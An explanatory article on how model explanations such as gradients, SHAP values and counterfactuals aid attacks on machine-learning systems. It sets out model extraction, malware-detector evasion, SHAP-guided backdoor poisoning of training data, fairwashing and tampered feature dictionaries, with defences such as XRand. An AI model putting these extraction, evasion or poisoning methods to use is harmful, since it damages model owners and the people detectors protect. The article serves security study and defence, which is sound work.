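# How explanations of AI models can be exploited: attacks that use them and attacks that falsify them

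## What an explanation reveals, and who receives it

An explanation of an AI model is any output, other than the prediction, meant to show why the model behaves as it does. Banks, hospitals and courts use models that learned their rules from data. In a large model, those rules are spread across millions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Explanation methods turn part of this information into a form people can use, such as a score for each input, a heat map over a photograph, or a sentence about what would have changed the outcome.

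Developers use explanations to catch faults in their models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. An explanation of one prediction showed that it rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. But information that helps a developer find a weakness also helps an outsider who wants to exploit it, copy the model or learn about the people in its data. And a firm whose model has faults that scrutiny would expose has a reason to give a false explanation. How serious either problem is depends on what the explanation contains and who receives it.

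### One refused loan, explained several ways

Take a lender that scores applicants with a weighted sum:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and the lender grants a loan at 70 points or more. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has been in the job for two years scores 60 − 30 + 10 = 40, so the lender refuses the loan. The lender keeps the weights and the cut-off secret. Real lenders' models are larger, but a reader can check every explanation of this one by hand.

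The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. Here it is 2, −3 and 5 for every applicant. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so a lender who discloses the gradient has disclosed the whole model except the cut-off. In a neural network, the gradient varies from input to input and gives only the slope at one point. For images, people usually display the gradient as a saliency map, a picture with one value for each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used such maps to highlight the areas of a photograph that distinguish one class from the others.

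LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, doesn't need access to the internals of the target, meaning the model being explained, attacked or audited. It makes altered copies of one input, records the target's output for each, and fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The fitted model g keeps the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² small, where f is the target, z runs over the altered copies and π(z) shrinks with distance from the original. A further penalty keeps g short enough to read. For the lender's formula, with the raw numbers as inputs and no limit on length, LIME again returns 2, −3 and 5. For a curved model, it returns a linear approximation that holds only near the chosen input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter locally may not matter overall, and vice versa.

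SHAP starts from the average applicant. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, using Shapley values, a rule for sharing out credit that comes from cooperative game theory. In general this means averaging each feature's effect over every order in which one could take the features into account. For a linear model with independent features the calculation collapses to the weight times the distance from the average:

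| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousands) | 2 | 30 | 40 | −20 |
| Debt (£ thousands) | −3 | 10 | 8 | −6 |
| Years in current job | 5 | 2 | 6 | −20 |
| Score | | 40 | 86 | −46 |

The values add up, since 86 − 46 = 40. They also combine facts about the model with facts about the person. Anyone who knows the income weight and the average income can use the −20 to calculate that the applicant earns £30,000. An applicant who knows their own salary and the average can calculate the weight instead.

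A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) provides the standard example, in which a loan applicant earning £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The formula above reproduces those figures, because 90 − 30 + 10 = 70. The applicant receives a point on the decision boundary, the surface that separates approvals from refusals.

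A counterfactual can reveal more than that point, depending on how the lender chose it. Wang, Qian and Miao note in *DualCF* (2022) that, for a linear model, the nearest counterfactual lies along the gradient, at right angles to the boundary. If a thousand pounds and a year count as equal distances, the nearest approved version of this applicant earns about £31,600, owes £7,600 and has 5.9 years in the job. Those changes, roughly +1.6, −2.4 and +3.9, are in the ratio 2 : −3 : 5, which reveals the model's relative weights. The income-only version reveals just one boundary point, and most applicants would find it easier to act on.

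All of these explanations concern one applicant. A surrogate is a separate, simpler model trained to imitate the target across many inputs, such as the rule "lend if income is at least £40,000 and debt is under £12,000". Whoever receives it has a rough working copy of the target. Surrogates are usually judged by their fidelity, which *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines as the share of inputs on which the surrogate and target agree. A rule that matches the lender's decision on 94 of 100 applicants has a fidelity of 0.94, but this figure doesn't show which six applicants the rule gets wrong. Fidelity is also used to judge copies made by thieves, and has the same limitation there.

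Some explanations describe the interior of a neural network, which the lender's formula doesn't have. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A feature dictionary is a catalogue of directions in the space of those activations, many of which match a recognisable concept. Its encoder works out which few directions are active at a given moment, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The dictionaries hold from about 16,000 to a million directions, with a target of 10 to 150 active at once. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets anyone browse some of them on a public web page. An interpretability artefact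 is a released result of this kind, whether a dictionary, a single direction, a circuit or a set of stored activations. It gives its holder coordinates inside the network, whereas a saliency map or a SHAP report gives facts about inputs and outputs.

### True explanations put to use, and explanations made to mislead

Wachter and colleagues listed the reasons firms have for not explaining their models: an explanation could reveal trade secrets, violate other people's privacy, or help applicants game the system. Each of these risks corresponds to an attacker who wants the explanation to be accurate.

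A competitor who wants the lender's formula without paying to develop it may try to rebuild the model from its outputs. This is called model extraction, and it harms the lender. A fraudster may want to get a loan with false details or, in other fields, to get malicious software past a filter. Altering an input so that the model misclassifies it is called evasion. The model's weights help a fraudster choose the easiest lie, because they show that one invented year of employment adds as much to the score as £2,500 of invented income. An honest applicant can use the same fact to decide what to improve, so nobody can give it to honest applicants while withholding it from fraudsters.

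The snooper wants private information about people. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data, which matters if the data came from, say, a clinic. Model inversion means reconstructing a private record or a hidden attribute of it. The person exposed need not be in the training data. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, that inversion often targets the data users submit when they ask for a prediction. The lender may lose nothing, and so may have little reason to notice the attack.

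In the other kind of attack, the explanation misleads its reader. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, divides the field into attacks that explanations strengthen and attacks on explanations. In one of its examples, someone alters a medical scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, and a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. In another, an attacker changes the weights of a fraud-detection model so that fraudulent transactions pass and the accompanying explanations look normal. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort attacks on explanations by whether the attacker changes the input, the data, the model or the explanation method. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a published feature dictionary can itself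 have been tampered with.

According to Pachl and colleagues, most attacks on explanations assume the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. The likely attackers are therefore developers and insiders, whereas the competitor, the fraudster and the snooper can often be ordinary customers.

Often the insider is the firm itself. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A company that builds a skin-cancer system with the doctors who will use it benefits from making the explanations as helpful as possible. But when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant wants grounds to contest the decision and the bank wants there to be none. As the system's creator, the bank normally also supplies the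 explanation.

Aïvodji and colleagues consider a company that fears an audit of its model's fairness. They use "fairwashing" to mean promoting the false impression that the model respects ethical values such as fairness. The company deceives the auditor, or the users if they do the checking, and the harm falls on whichever group the model treats worse. Aïvodji and colleagues measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the difference in the rate of favourable decisions between two groups that differ in a sensitive attribute such as race or sex.

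Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and the lender's model grants loans to 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The rates are 0.60 and 0.40, so the gap is 0.20. Now take a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.94 whose six disagreements are all women whom the lender refused and the surrogate would accept. Its rate for women is 26 out of 50, or 0.52, and its gap is 0.08. An auditor who sees only the surrogate sees less than half of the true gap, next to a fidelity figure that looks reassuring. (The gap is a blunt measure in any case. It compares approval rates and ignores whether the applicants would have repaid; other fairness measures compare error rates instead.)

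### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Security researchers classify attackers and auditors by how much access they have to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and study its outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its parameters, activations and gradients, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is limited access to its internals, and outside-the-box access covers documents, code and data about how the developers built and deployed it.

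Explanations fit these categories badly. In Casper and colleagues' table of techniques, attacks that use gradients are out of reach for black-box and grey-box users. Yet a service that attaches an input gradient to every answer puts gradients in each customer's hands while its parameters stay secret. One such answer from the lender discloses all three weights; a bare refusal discloses only that the applicant fell short of an unknown cut-off. Papers apply the label "black-box" to both services. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies that use explanations for extraction, membership inference or inversion, object to this usage. To call the gradient service white-box would be wrong as well, they argue, because the attacker never sees the parameters. They record what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the interface discloses, and then ask how the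 explanation reached the attacker. They find five paths:

- **Released by the service.** The attacker sends a query and receives the explanation with the answer. Most of the 25 studies assume this.
- **Derived by the attacker.** The service returns only predictions, and the attacker computes explanations from them or from a home-made copy of the model. If the lender reports scores, an applicant who resubmits the form with £1,000 more income sees the score rise by 2 and has the income weight.
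- **Leaked from another person's report.** Someone else legitimately received an explanation, which the attacker then obtains through sharing, interception or theft.
- **Available to insiders.** The attacker uses quantities that normally stay within training and debugging, such as the influence of each training record on the model.
- **Published as a global artefact.** The owner releases a surrogate of the whole model, and anyone can study it offline from then on.

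A precaution against one attack can leave others possible. Switching off the explanation service does not stop attackers from deriving explanations themselves, and capping queries does not protect a stolen SHAP report, from which a thief who knows the weights and averages can recover the victim's salary. Because the thief in that case is not the person who requested the explanation, Oksuz and colleagues want threat models to name the caller, the data subject and the adversary separately. The published artefacts in their review are surrogates. The review does not cover feature dictionaries, but the most important point here applies to both, which is that the publisher cannot take them back once people have downloaded them.

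None of this establishes how much harm the explanation itself does, since an attacker can learn a good deal from predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues propose to measure the difference, which they call marginal leakage:

marginal leakage = success with predictions and explanations − success with predictions only

Both terms must refer to the same attacker, with the same background knowledge and the same number of queries. If a copying attack reaches a fidelity of 0.93 with explanations and 0.85 without them, the marginal leakage is 0.08. (When the measure is an error, where lower is better for the attacker, the sign flips.)

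How much an explanation adds to what an attacker can learn depends heavily on the number of queries. With a single query to the lender, an attacker gets three weights from a gradient but next to nothing from a refusal. With ten thousand queries, the same attacker could map the decision boundary from approvals and refusals alone, and the gradient would add almost nothing. It can therefore be more informative to report how many queries an explanation saves at a fixed fidelity.

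The effect of explanations can't be isolated in many published attacks, because their designers changed the attack method and added explanations at the same time. Oksuz and colleagues single out a 2024 membership-inference attack whose designers also tested a version without explanations. That version also improved substantially on older attacks.

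## Using explanations to fool a model or poison its training data

A fraudster filling in the lender's form could try false answers in each of its three boxes. Evasion is harder when the input is large. A standard colour photograph for an image classifier contains about 150,000 numbers, a program file can contain millions of bytes, and most changes to either won't fool the model. An attribution ranks the inputs by their influence on the decision, so an attacker who has one can skip much of the trial and error.

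### How a saliency map shortens the search

An attacker with black-box access often begins by estimating the input gradient, since it shows which small changes will move the score fastest. They pick a random pattern of noise, add it to the image, subtract it from the image, and compare the model's two scores. Repeating this with many patterns gives

estimated gradient = average of u × [f(x + δu) − f(x − δu)] / 2δ

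where f is the model's score for the correct class, x is the image, u is a noise pattern and δ is a small step size. The attacker moves the image in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process until the label changes. With 150,000 dimensions, nearly every random pattern lies almost at right angles to the true gradient. Each comparison therefore yields very little information, and the estimate can stay noisy for thousands of queries.

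In *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) biased the noise towards the explanation. They replaced each noise vector u with √λ × u + √(1 − λ) × e, where e is the explanation scaled to length 1. A smaller λ gives the explanation more weight. Setting λ to 1 restores the ordinary attack, so comparing the two attacks isolates what the explanation adds. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies fail to isolate this effect.

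Their analysis describes a tradeoff between variance and bias in the estimate. Without an explanation, the variance grows with the number of input values. Relying on the explanation lowers the variance but introduces a bias proportional to (1 − λ)² × (1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the explanation and the true gradient. This bias is zero if the explanation is the gradient. If the explanation points in another direction, it misleads the attacker, and further queries don't correct the error.

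The target was ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the test set was 100 photographs that the model classified correctly. In the version below, the attacker saw its probabilities and could alter each image only slightly.

| Explanation the attacker received | Success after 1,000 queries | Success after 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Gradient | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Gradient without its plus and minus signs | 10.0% | 46.7% |
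| Integrated Gradients, used directly | 23.3% | 23.3% |

With the gradient, 1,000 queries achieved far more than 8,000 did without it. Quan and colleagues put the saving at more than tenfold for the same success rate. When the model returned only a label, the gradient raised success after 1,000 queries from 1.7% to 61%. Their variance formula accounts for the direction of this effect better than for its size: at λ = 0.9, the setting in the experiments, it gives a reduction of only about 19%. (The derivation fixes the strength of the random noise, and weaker noise would give the explanation more influence.)

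The other rows matter more to anyone choosing which explanations to display. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, and its bias is why the attack stalls at 23.3%. Many saliency maps drop the signs to look cleaner, and this alone removes most of the attacker's early advantage. Without signs, LIME and Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions of an image, helped the attacker little. When Grad-CAM kept its signs, training a surrogate to match both the target's answers and its explanations cut the number of queries two- to threefold. Quan and colleagues add that the attacks still need work before they are practical against services that restrict access.

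### Evading malware detectors

Malware authors have a stronger motive to fool a model than people who alter photographs to do so. They can't change a program as freely as someone can recolour pixels, because one wrong byte can stop it from running. Knowing which few features matter to the model is therefore more useful to them.

Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020), in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, assumed an attacker who never sees an explanation from the target. The attacker trains a substitute detector, explains that, and alters the highest-ranked features that can change without breaking the program. The target was a set of decision trees that reads 2,381 features of a Windows file, and the substitute was a small neural network. Of the malicious files the target had caught, the attack got between 34% and 38% past it, changing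 fewer than four features on average. Four explanation methods performed almost identically. What mattered was how much the attacker already knew:

| What the substitute shared with the target | Success, features ranked by SHAP | Success, features ranked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and features | 37.7% | 36.4% |
| Features only | 35.1% | 11.5% |
| Some of the features | 34.4% | 0.1% |

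The explanation gave a well-informed attacker a gain of about one percentage point and a poorly informed attacker a gain of 34. The poorly informed attacker gained so much because two detectors with different designs and training data still ranked the important features in much the same order. However, each detector was trained on half of the same public collection, so there might be less agreement with a vendor's private data. The attack did not depend on the vendor publishing explanations, so withholding them would not have stopped it.

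Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, also began with one detector that the attacker knew fully. They ranked features by how widely each one's SHAP values ranged and by how many malicious files it pushed towards detection. Using this ranking to alter Android malware cut the detection rates of four machine-learning detectors by 91.75% on average. An attack built on one detector worked on another to the extent that both relied on the same features. The altered files also got past an average of 36.69 of 60 commercial antivirus engines. That number overstates the effect of the changes because engines also miss some unaltered malware. In the paper's opening example, 28 of 67 engines missed the original file.

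Explanations can help an attacker choose where to change a file to evade a malware detector that reads raw bytes. *Explainability Guided Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Malware Detectors* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) computed a SHAP value for every byte that MalConv, a standard research detector, takes in, then added these up by region of the file and by smaller subsections. Changes in high-scoring places evaded MalConv more often and more efficiently than changes in random places. The study's implications for real attacks are limited for two reasons. Some of the changes broke the program, which made it harmless even if it passed the detector. The attacker also had white-box access and used gradients to craft the changes, so SHAP only summarized information the attacker already had into a choice of where to make them.

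### Planting a back door in the training data

An attacker who can get files into a detector's training set can prepare the evasion in advance. Security companies buy large volumes of labelled programs from services to which anyone can submit files. The services label each file by running several antivirus engines, so the attacker cannot choose the labels but can submit harmless programs that all carry the same unusual combination of feature values. A detector trained on those files learns to associate the combination, called a trigger, with harmless software. The attacker later adds the trigger to malware.

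In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) used SHAP to choose the trigger. Summing a feature's SHAP values over many files shows how strongly that feature pushes the classifier's decisions, and in which direction. One strategy picks influential features and gives them values that carry little weight for either class, so that little evidence contradicts the planted files. The other copies a combination of feature values that many genuine harmless programs already have, which makes the trigger harder to spot.

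On a training set of 600,000 Windows files, the first strategy needed 6,000 planted files, or 1%, and a trigger of eight features. The poisoned detector recognised less than 3% of the trigger-carrying malware that a clean detector had caught. Its accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1%, so the usual tests would not have revealed the poisoning. A neural network required a larger trigger and still detected 5% of the malware when the trigger had 32 features.

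Those figures assume that the attacker can set features freely. Severi and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,351 features that their tool could alter on arbitrary Windows programs. When an attacker could change only those features and could only query the model, the model detected about 45% of the malware carrying the trigger. An attacker limited to the same features, with no access to the model and a fifth of the training data, reduced detection by about 11%, or by 40% if 4% of the training set was poisoned. Adding the trigger also sometimes stopped the malware from working. When Severi and colleagues ran a sample of the altered malware, between 61% and 66% of it still behaved maliciously.

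All the strategies in these tests used SHAP to choose features, so the tests don't show how well a trigger chosen another way would have worked. *Survey on Explainability-Weaponising Adversarial Attack Vectors against Deep Neural Networks* (May 2026) covers work from 2020 to 2025 and finds that research has focused mostly on evasion, and that poisoning is comparatively underexplored. Claims about how much explanations help poisoning therefore rest on fewer experiments than claims about evasion.

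### Gaming a rule once its reasons are known

People can also change their own inputs, sometimes without lying. The applicant who scored 40 needs 30 more points and could gain exactly that many by paying off the £10,000 debt, inventing six years of employment, or moving the debt into a spouse's name. The last option keeps the form accurate but leaves the household owing as much as before.

The first of these is improvement, because it makes the applicant more likely to repay, which is what the score is meant to predict. The other two are gaming, because they change the score without changing the likelihood of repayment. An applicant can also game the score without lying. If a long time in a job predicts repayment only because steady people tend to stay in their jobs, someone who stays in a bad job to raise their score has reported the truth but is no more likely to repay.

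An explanation of a model's decision does not show whether a feature causes the outcome. A weight of 5 on years in the job describes how the model calculates its score, and the weight would be the same whether long service caused repayment or was only correlated with it. An applicant who reads "more years in your job would have changed the decision" may take it as financial advice, though the lender may have no evidence that it is good advice.

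Gaming also harms honest applicants. Suppose 100 applicants really have six years' service and 90 of them repay. If 50 others, who repay 60% of the time, falsely claim six years, the lender sees 120 of 150 repay, and the apparent repayment rate for long service drops from 90% to 80%. When the lender retrains its model, the weight on service will probably fall, and applicants who really have long service will lose some of their points. Asking for payslips and employers' confirmations deters false claims without hiding the reasons for decisions, but it does little about the spouse's loan.

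The malware studies also exploited features that help predict whether a program is malicious but don't make it so. Rosenberg and colleagues altered, among other features, the time stamp recording when someone built the program, which has no effect on what the program does. An attacker can easily change the time stamp to mislead a detector that relies on it. A developer who finds such a feature in an explanation can remove it from the detector before an attacker exploits it.

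### Attackers who don't need the explanation, and defenders who do

These experiments suggest that a published explanation helps an attacker most when they have few queries, know little about the model and receive something close to the raw gradient. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient and learns nothing new from a published one. Attackers without that access can often make their own explanation from a substitute model or repeated queries. Severi and colleagues' query-only attacker calculated SHAP values this way, though this took considerable computing time.

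Defenders also use explanations to diagnose evasion attacks. An evasion rate measures how often an attack succeeds, but not which changes to the input caused the success. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) explained each input that had fooled the model, then checked whether the features behind the wrong answer were the ones the attacker had altered. Across malware and image classifiers, the alterations were only weakly linked to the wrong answer in an average of 45% of the successful inputs, and 36% of the alterations pushed the model towards the correct answer. Part of the weak link may come from the explanations, since LIME and SHAP only approximate the model. Defenders can use the diagnosis to find fragile features, but attackers can use it to drop changes that work against them. A case study in the paper used it to craft more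 accurate attacks.

Feature importance also helped to find poisoned files. When Severi and colleagues ran a standard anomaly detector on all the features, it found about 1% of the planted files. When they ran it on the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 files planted by the first strategy, but also discarded around 11,500 clean ones. The retrained decision-tree model then detected 99% of the malware carrying the trigger, up from 56%. The detector found only 204 of the 6,000 files planted by the better-hidden strategy, but that strategy had done less damage. When it was restricted to the 17 alterable features, the model had still caught 83% of the malware.

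Other defences have had mixed results. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a defence by Fidel and colleagues that uses SHAP values from a network's internal layers to tell adversarial inputs from normal ones. Another defence amplified the neurons tied to recognisable attributes, but Nicholas Carlini showed that a known attack defeated it.

### XRand: scrambling the most important features

A service can keep giving explanations but make them less useful for choosing a trigger. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *XRAND*, consider an online malware detector that returns a SHAP explanation with each answer. One explanation reveals little about the model as a whole, but an attacker who adds up many of them learns its top features. XRand first computes the same total and randomly swaps some of the top k features with features ranked just below them, favouring swaps that reduce accuracy least.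 It then adjusts each explanation as little as possible to fit the scrambled ranking. An attacker who adds up many explanations therefore gets the scrambled ranking.

The guarantee is a form of local differential privacy, which limits how much any output can reveal about the input that produced it. For each feature, the probability of a given result under one true ranking is at most e^ε times its probability under another. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but alters the explanation more. If each swap has 50 candidates, all equally harmful to accuracy, XRand's formula keeps a top feature in place about 5% of the time when ε is 1 and about 75% of the time when ε is 5. The ε values add up across features, so ten features with an ε of 0.5 each have a joint ε of 5. This limits the probability ratio to about 1.6 for any one feature and 148 for all ten.

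Nguyen and colleagues also derive limits on the share of poisoned data and the trigger size below which the attack cannot change a prediction. The scrambling stops at a set rank, and features below it keep their true values. More seriously, XRand alters the explanations but not the predictions, so an attacker who can query the model's scores can still calculate SHAP values from them, and one with similar data can explain a substitute model. XRand's privacy guarantee also does not cover the people whose records trained the model, because it protects only the order of the features.

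## Copying a model from its explanations

Some attackers in the malware studies trained a substitute detector and used it to work out how to evade the real one. Others, such as a competitor of the lender, want the copy itself. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) separates these motives because they call for different measures of success. An attacker who wants to sell predictions needs an accurate copy, which gives the right answers. An attacker preparing a further attack needs a copy with high fidelity, which repeats the target's answers even where they are wrong. The strongest result is functional equivalence, in which the copy and the target agree on every possible input.

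An attacker can extract a model without explanations. One who sees the lender's scores can work out all three weights from four applications, changing one feature at a time. Explanations reduce the number of queries needed, which matters when each one costs money or might attract attention.

### Finding a network's hidden units from jumps in its gradient

A single query that returns the lender's gradient replaces those four applications. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) begins with this case. For a linear model that reads the 784 pixels of a small image, it compares recovering the weights from one gradient query with recovering them from 784 queries that return only predictions. Converting the score into a probability p doesn't hide the weights. With the usual logistic formula, the gradient is the weights multiplied by p × (1 − p), so the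 attacker can divide by that factor to recover them.

Neural networks are harder because their gradient varies. Milli and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The whole network is

f(x) = w₁ × max(A₁·x, 0) + … + wₕ × max(Aₕ·x, 0)

where h is the number of hidden units, Aᵢ lists the input weights of unit i, and wᵢ is the weight on its output. Each unit is on in one half of the input space and off in the other. The gradient at any point is the sum of the contributions wᵢAᵢ from the units that are on. It stays constant until the input crosses the boundary where some unit switches, and then it jumps by exactly that unit's contribution.

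Take a network with two inputs and two units, f = 2 × max(x₁, 0) + 3 × max(x₂, 0). The attacker doesn't know this formula. They draw a random line through the input space, say from (3, 6) to (−7, −4), and request gradients along it:

| Point on the line | Gradient returned |
|---|---|
| (3, 6), the start | (2, 3) |
| (−7, −4), the end | (0, 0) |
| (−2, 1), the midpoint | (0, 3) |
| (0.5, 3.5), a quarter of the way | (2, 3) |

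The gradients at the start and the midpoint differ, so a unit switches somewhere between them. The gradient a quarter of the way along still matches the start, so the switch lies between (0.5, 3.5) and (−2, 1). Each further query halves the interval. Once the interval is tiny, the attacker subtracts the gradients on either side, which gives (2, 3) − (0, 3) = (2, 0). These are the first unit's weights, 2 on the first input and 0 on the second. Further along the line, the gradient changes from (0, 3) to (0, 0), which reveals the other unit's weights, (0, 3).

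The subtraction can't distinguish a unit that switches on when x₁ is positive from one that switches on when x₁ is negative, because both can produce the same jump. To find out which units the network has, the attacker writes down both versions of each unit, gives each version an unknown coefficient of 1, 0 or −1, and asks for ordinary predictions at (1, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −1) and (−1, −2). The predictions are 5, 8, 0 and 0. Only one set of coefficients fits them. It keeps the two units that respond to positive inputs and discards the others, which gives the attacker the exact network.

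If the line crossed two boundaries almost together, the jump would mix two units and the subtraction would fail. Milli and colleagues prove that this is unlikely on a random line. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs on the order of h × log(h/δ) queries, regardless of the number of inputs, d. No attacker could do much better, because the network has dh + h parameters and each gradient reveals only about d numbers. An attacker who sees only predictions can run the same algorithm by estimating every gradient from small changes to each input, but needs roughly d times as many queries.

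The proof assumes that the network has one hidden layer and no constant terms, and that the service returns exact gradients. It also assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out a network with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to a network with another layer.

### Training a copy to match the gradients

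For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy g to imitate the target f instead of recovering it exactly. They penalised differences between the two models' predictions, as is usual, and added a second penalty, ‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖², for differences between their gradients. They also trained copies without the second penalty. In both cases the copy had the same architecture as the target and the queries came from the same pool of 10,000 images, so the difference between the results measures how much the gradients contributed.

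On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. Copying the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 prediction-only queries. Gradients helped less with VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image classifiers closer to those in real use, where they cut the queries needed for 75% accuracy about tenfold. They helped very little when the attacker guessed the architecture wrongly and copied a VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

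Gradients helped attackers more when they had no images of digits to use as queries. When Milli and colleagues queried the MNIST network with random noise, ten gradients produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 predictions produced one with 71%.

These ratios count queries, which is the right measure for a service that charges or limits customers by the request. But the number of queries is a poor measure of how much information the service reveals, because a gradient query returns far more than a prediction does. A gradient for a 784-pixel image contains at least 784 numbers, so ten of them contain at least 7,840.

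Many services process their gradients before displaying them. Milli and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy versions of the image to give a cleaner map. They chose the settings that produced the best-looking maps, and the copies learned from these maps almost as fast as from raw gradients.

### Copying without any data, and why smoothing then matters

*MEGEX* (2021) considers an attacker who has no suitable images and wants to query the target with something better than noise. The attacker trains a generator and the copy against each other. The generator learns to produce images on which the copy's and the target's outputs differ, and the copy learns to match the target's outputs on those images. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how changing each pixel would affect that difference, which depends on the input gradients of both models.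 They can compute the copy's gradients directly, but without explanations they must estimate the target's from extra queries, much as the evasion attackers did with patterns of noise. If the service returns input gradients, the attacker can train the generator exactly as they would with white-box access.

Oksuz and colleagues report results from a later version of this work. On CIFAR-10, the attack without gradients reached 81.13% accuracy after 20 million queries. The attack with gradients reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million queries, and 91.61% after 20 million. The two attacks had closely matched architectures and training, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the explanation. It may still overstate the saving in queries, because the reproduced attack without gradients fell short of its published accuracy of 88.1%.

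This attack worked much less well when Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in a follow-up with the same title, replaced the raw gradients with processed ones. The target was a ResNet-34 with 95.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacker could make a good copy only with raw gradients. With SmoothGrad, the copies had about 60% accuracy when it averaged gradients over 25 noisy images, and about 40% when it used ten or fewer. Integrated Gradients also led to about 40%.

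This is because neither method returns the gradient at the image the attacker sent. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at neighbouring images, and averaging more of them reduces the error from any one neighbour, which would explain why 25 neighbours helped the attacker more than ten. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a black image to the attacker's image. Miura and colleagues tried to estimate the raw gradient from the difference between its explanations for an image and a very slightly brighter version. This had worked on networks of up to four layers in their earlier work. Deeper networks consist of so many small linear pieces that even a tiny change in brightness can move the image into another piece, where the gradient is different.

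Milli and colleagues' attackers probably coped better with SmoothGrad because they already had suitable images and used gradients only as an extra training signal. An attacker without images uses the gradient to decide what to send, so errors in it lead to uninformative queries. The difficulty of the task matters too. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, SmoothGrad worked about as well as the raw gradient. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, even an untrained generator produced a good copy, so that dataset can't show whether explanations helped. A service that smooths its gradients to make them readable may gain some protection, but can't rely on it.

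Query limits are a more dependable obstacle to this kind of attack. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one customer would need almost seven years to make 2.5 million queries. But the same limit would barely delay the attacker who copied Milli and colleagues' MNIST network with ten queries.

### Counterfactuals as points on the boundary

Lenders are more likely to give applicants counterfactuals than gradients. Aïvodji and colleagues were the first to use counterfactuals for extraction. In their method, the attacker submits an input and records the model's answer and the counterfactual, which gets the opposite answer. The attacker trains the copy on both the input and the counterfactual, so each query supplies two labelled examples, and the counterfactual lies close to the decision boundary.

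Their main test used Adult Income, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, with a neural network that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. They varied how much the attacker knew about the data when making up queries:

| What the attacker knew about the data | Explanations | Queries | Fidelity of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full distribution | Counterfactuals | 1,000 | 94–95% |
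| How common each value of each feature was | Counterfactuals | 1,000 | About 93% |
| Only the possible values | Counterfactuals | 1,000 | 84–86% |
| The full distribution | None | 8,059 | 81% |

Knowing the target's architecture made no significant difference to the copies, but they improved when the service returned several varied counterfactuals for each query. Varied counterfactuals are also more useful to applicants, who can choose the change that suits them.

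The gap of about 13 points in the last row of the table probably overstates the marginal leakage, meaning what the explanation itself adds. About 76% of the people in Adult Income earn $50,000 or less, and the copy trained without counterfactuals had an accuracy of 76%, so it may have learned little more than to answer "no". On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the fidelity of the corresponding copy rose from 71% to 85% when the attacker could try several architectures, which suggests that these baselines were fragile. The counterfactual attacker also had perfectly balanced training data, since every query came with a counterfactual that had the opposite answer. An attacker who sees only labels could achieve some of that balance by giving more weight to the rarer answer.

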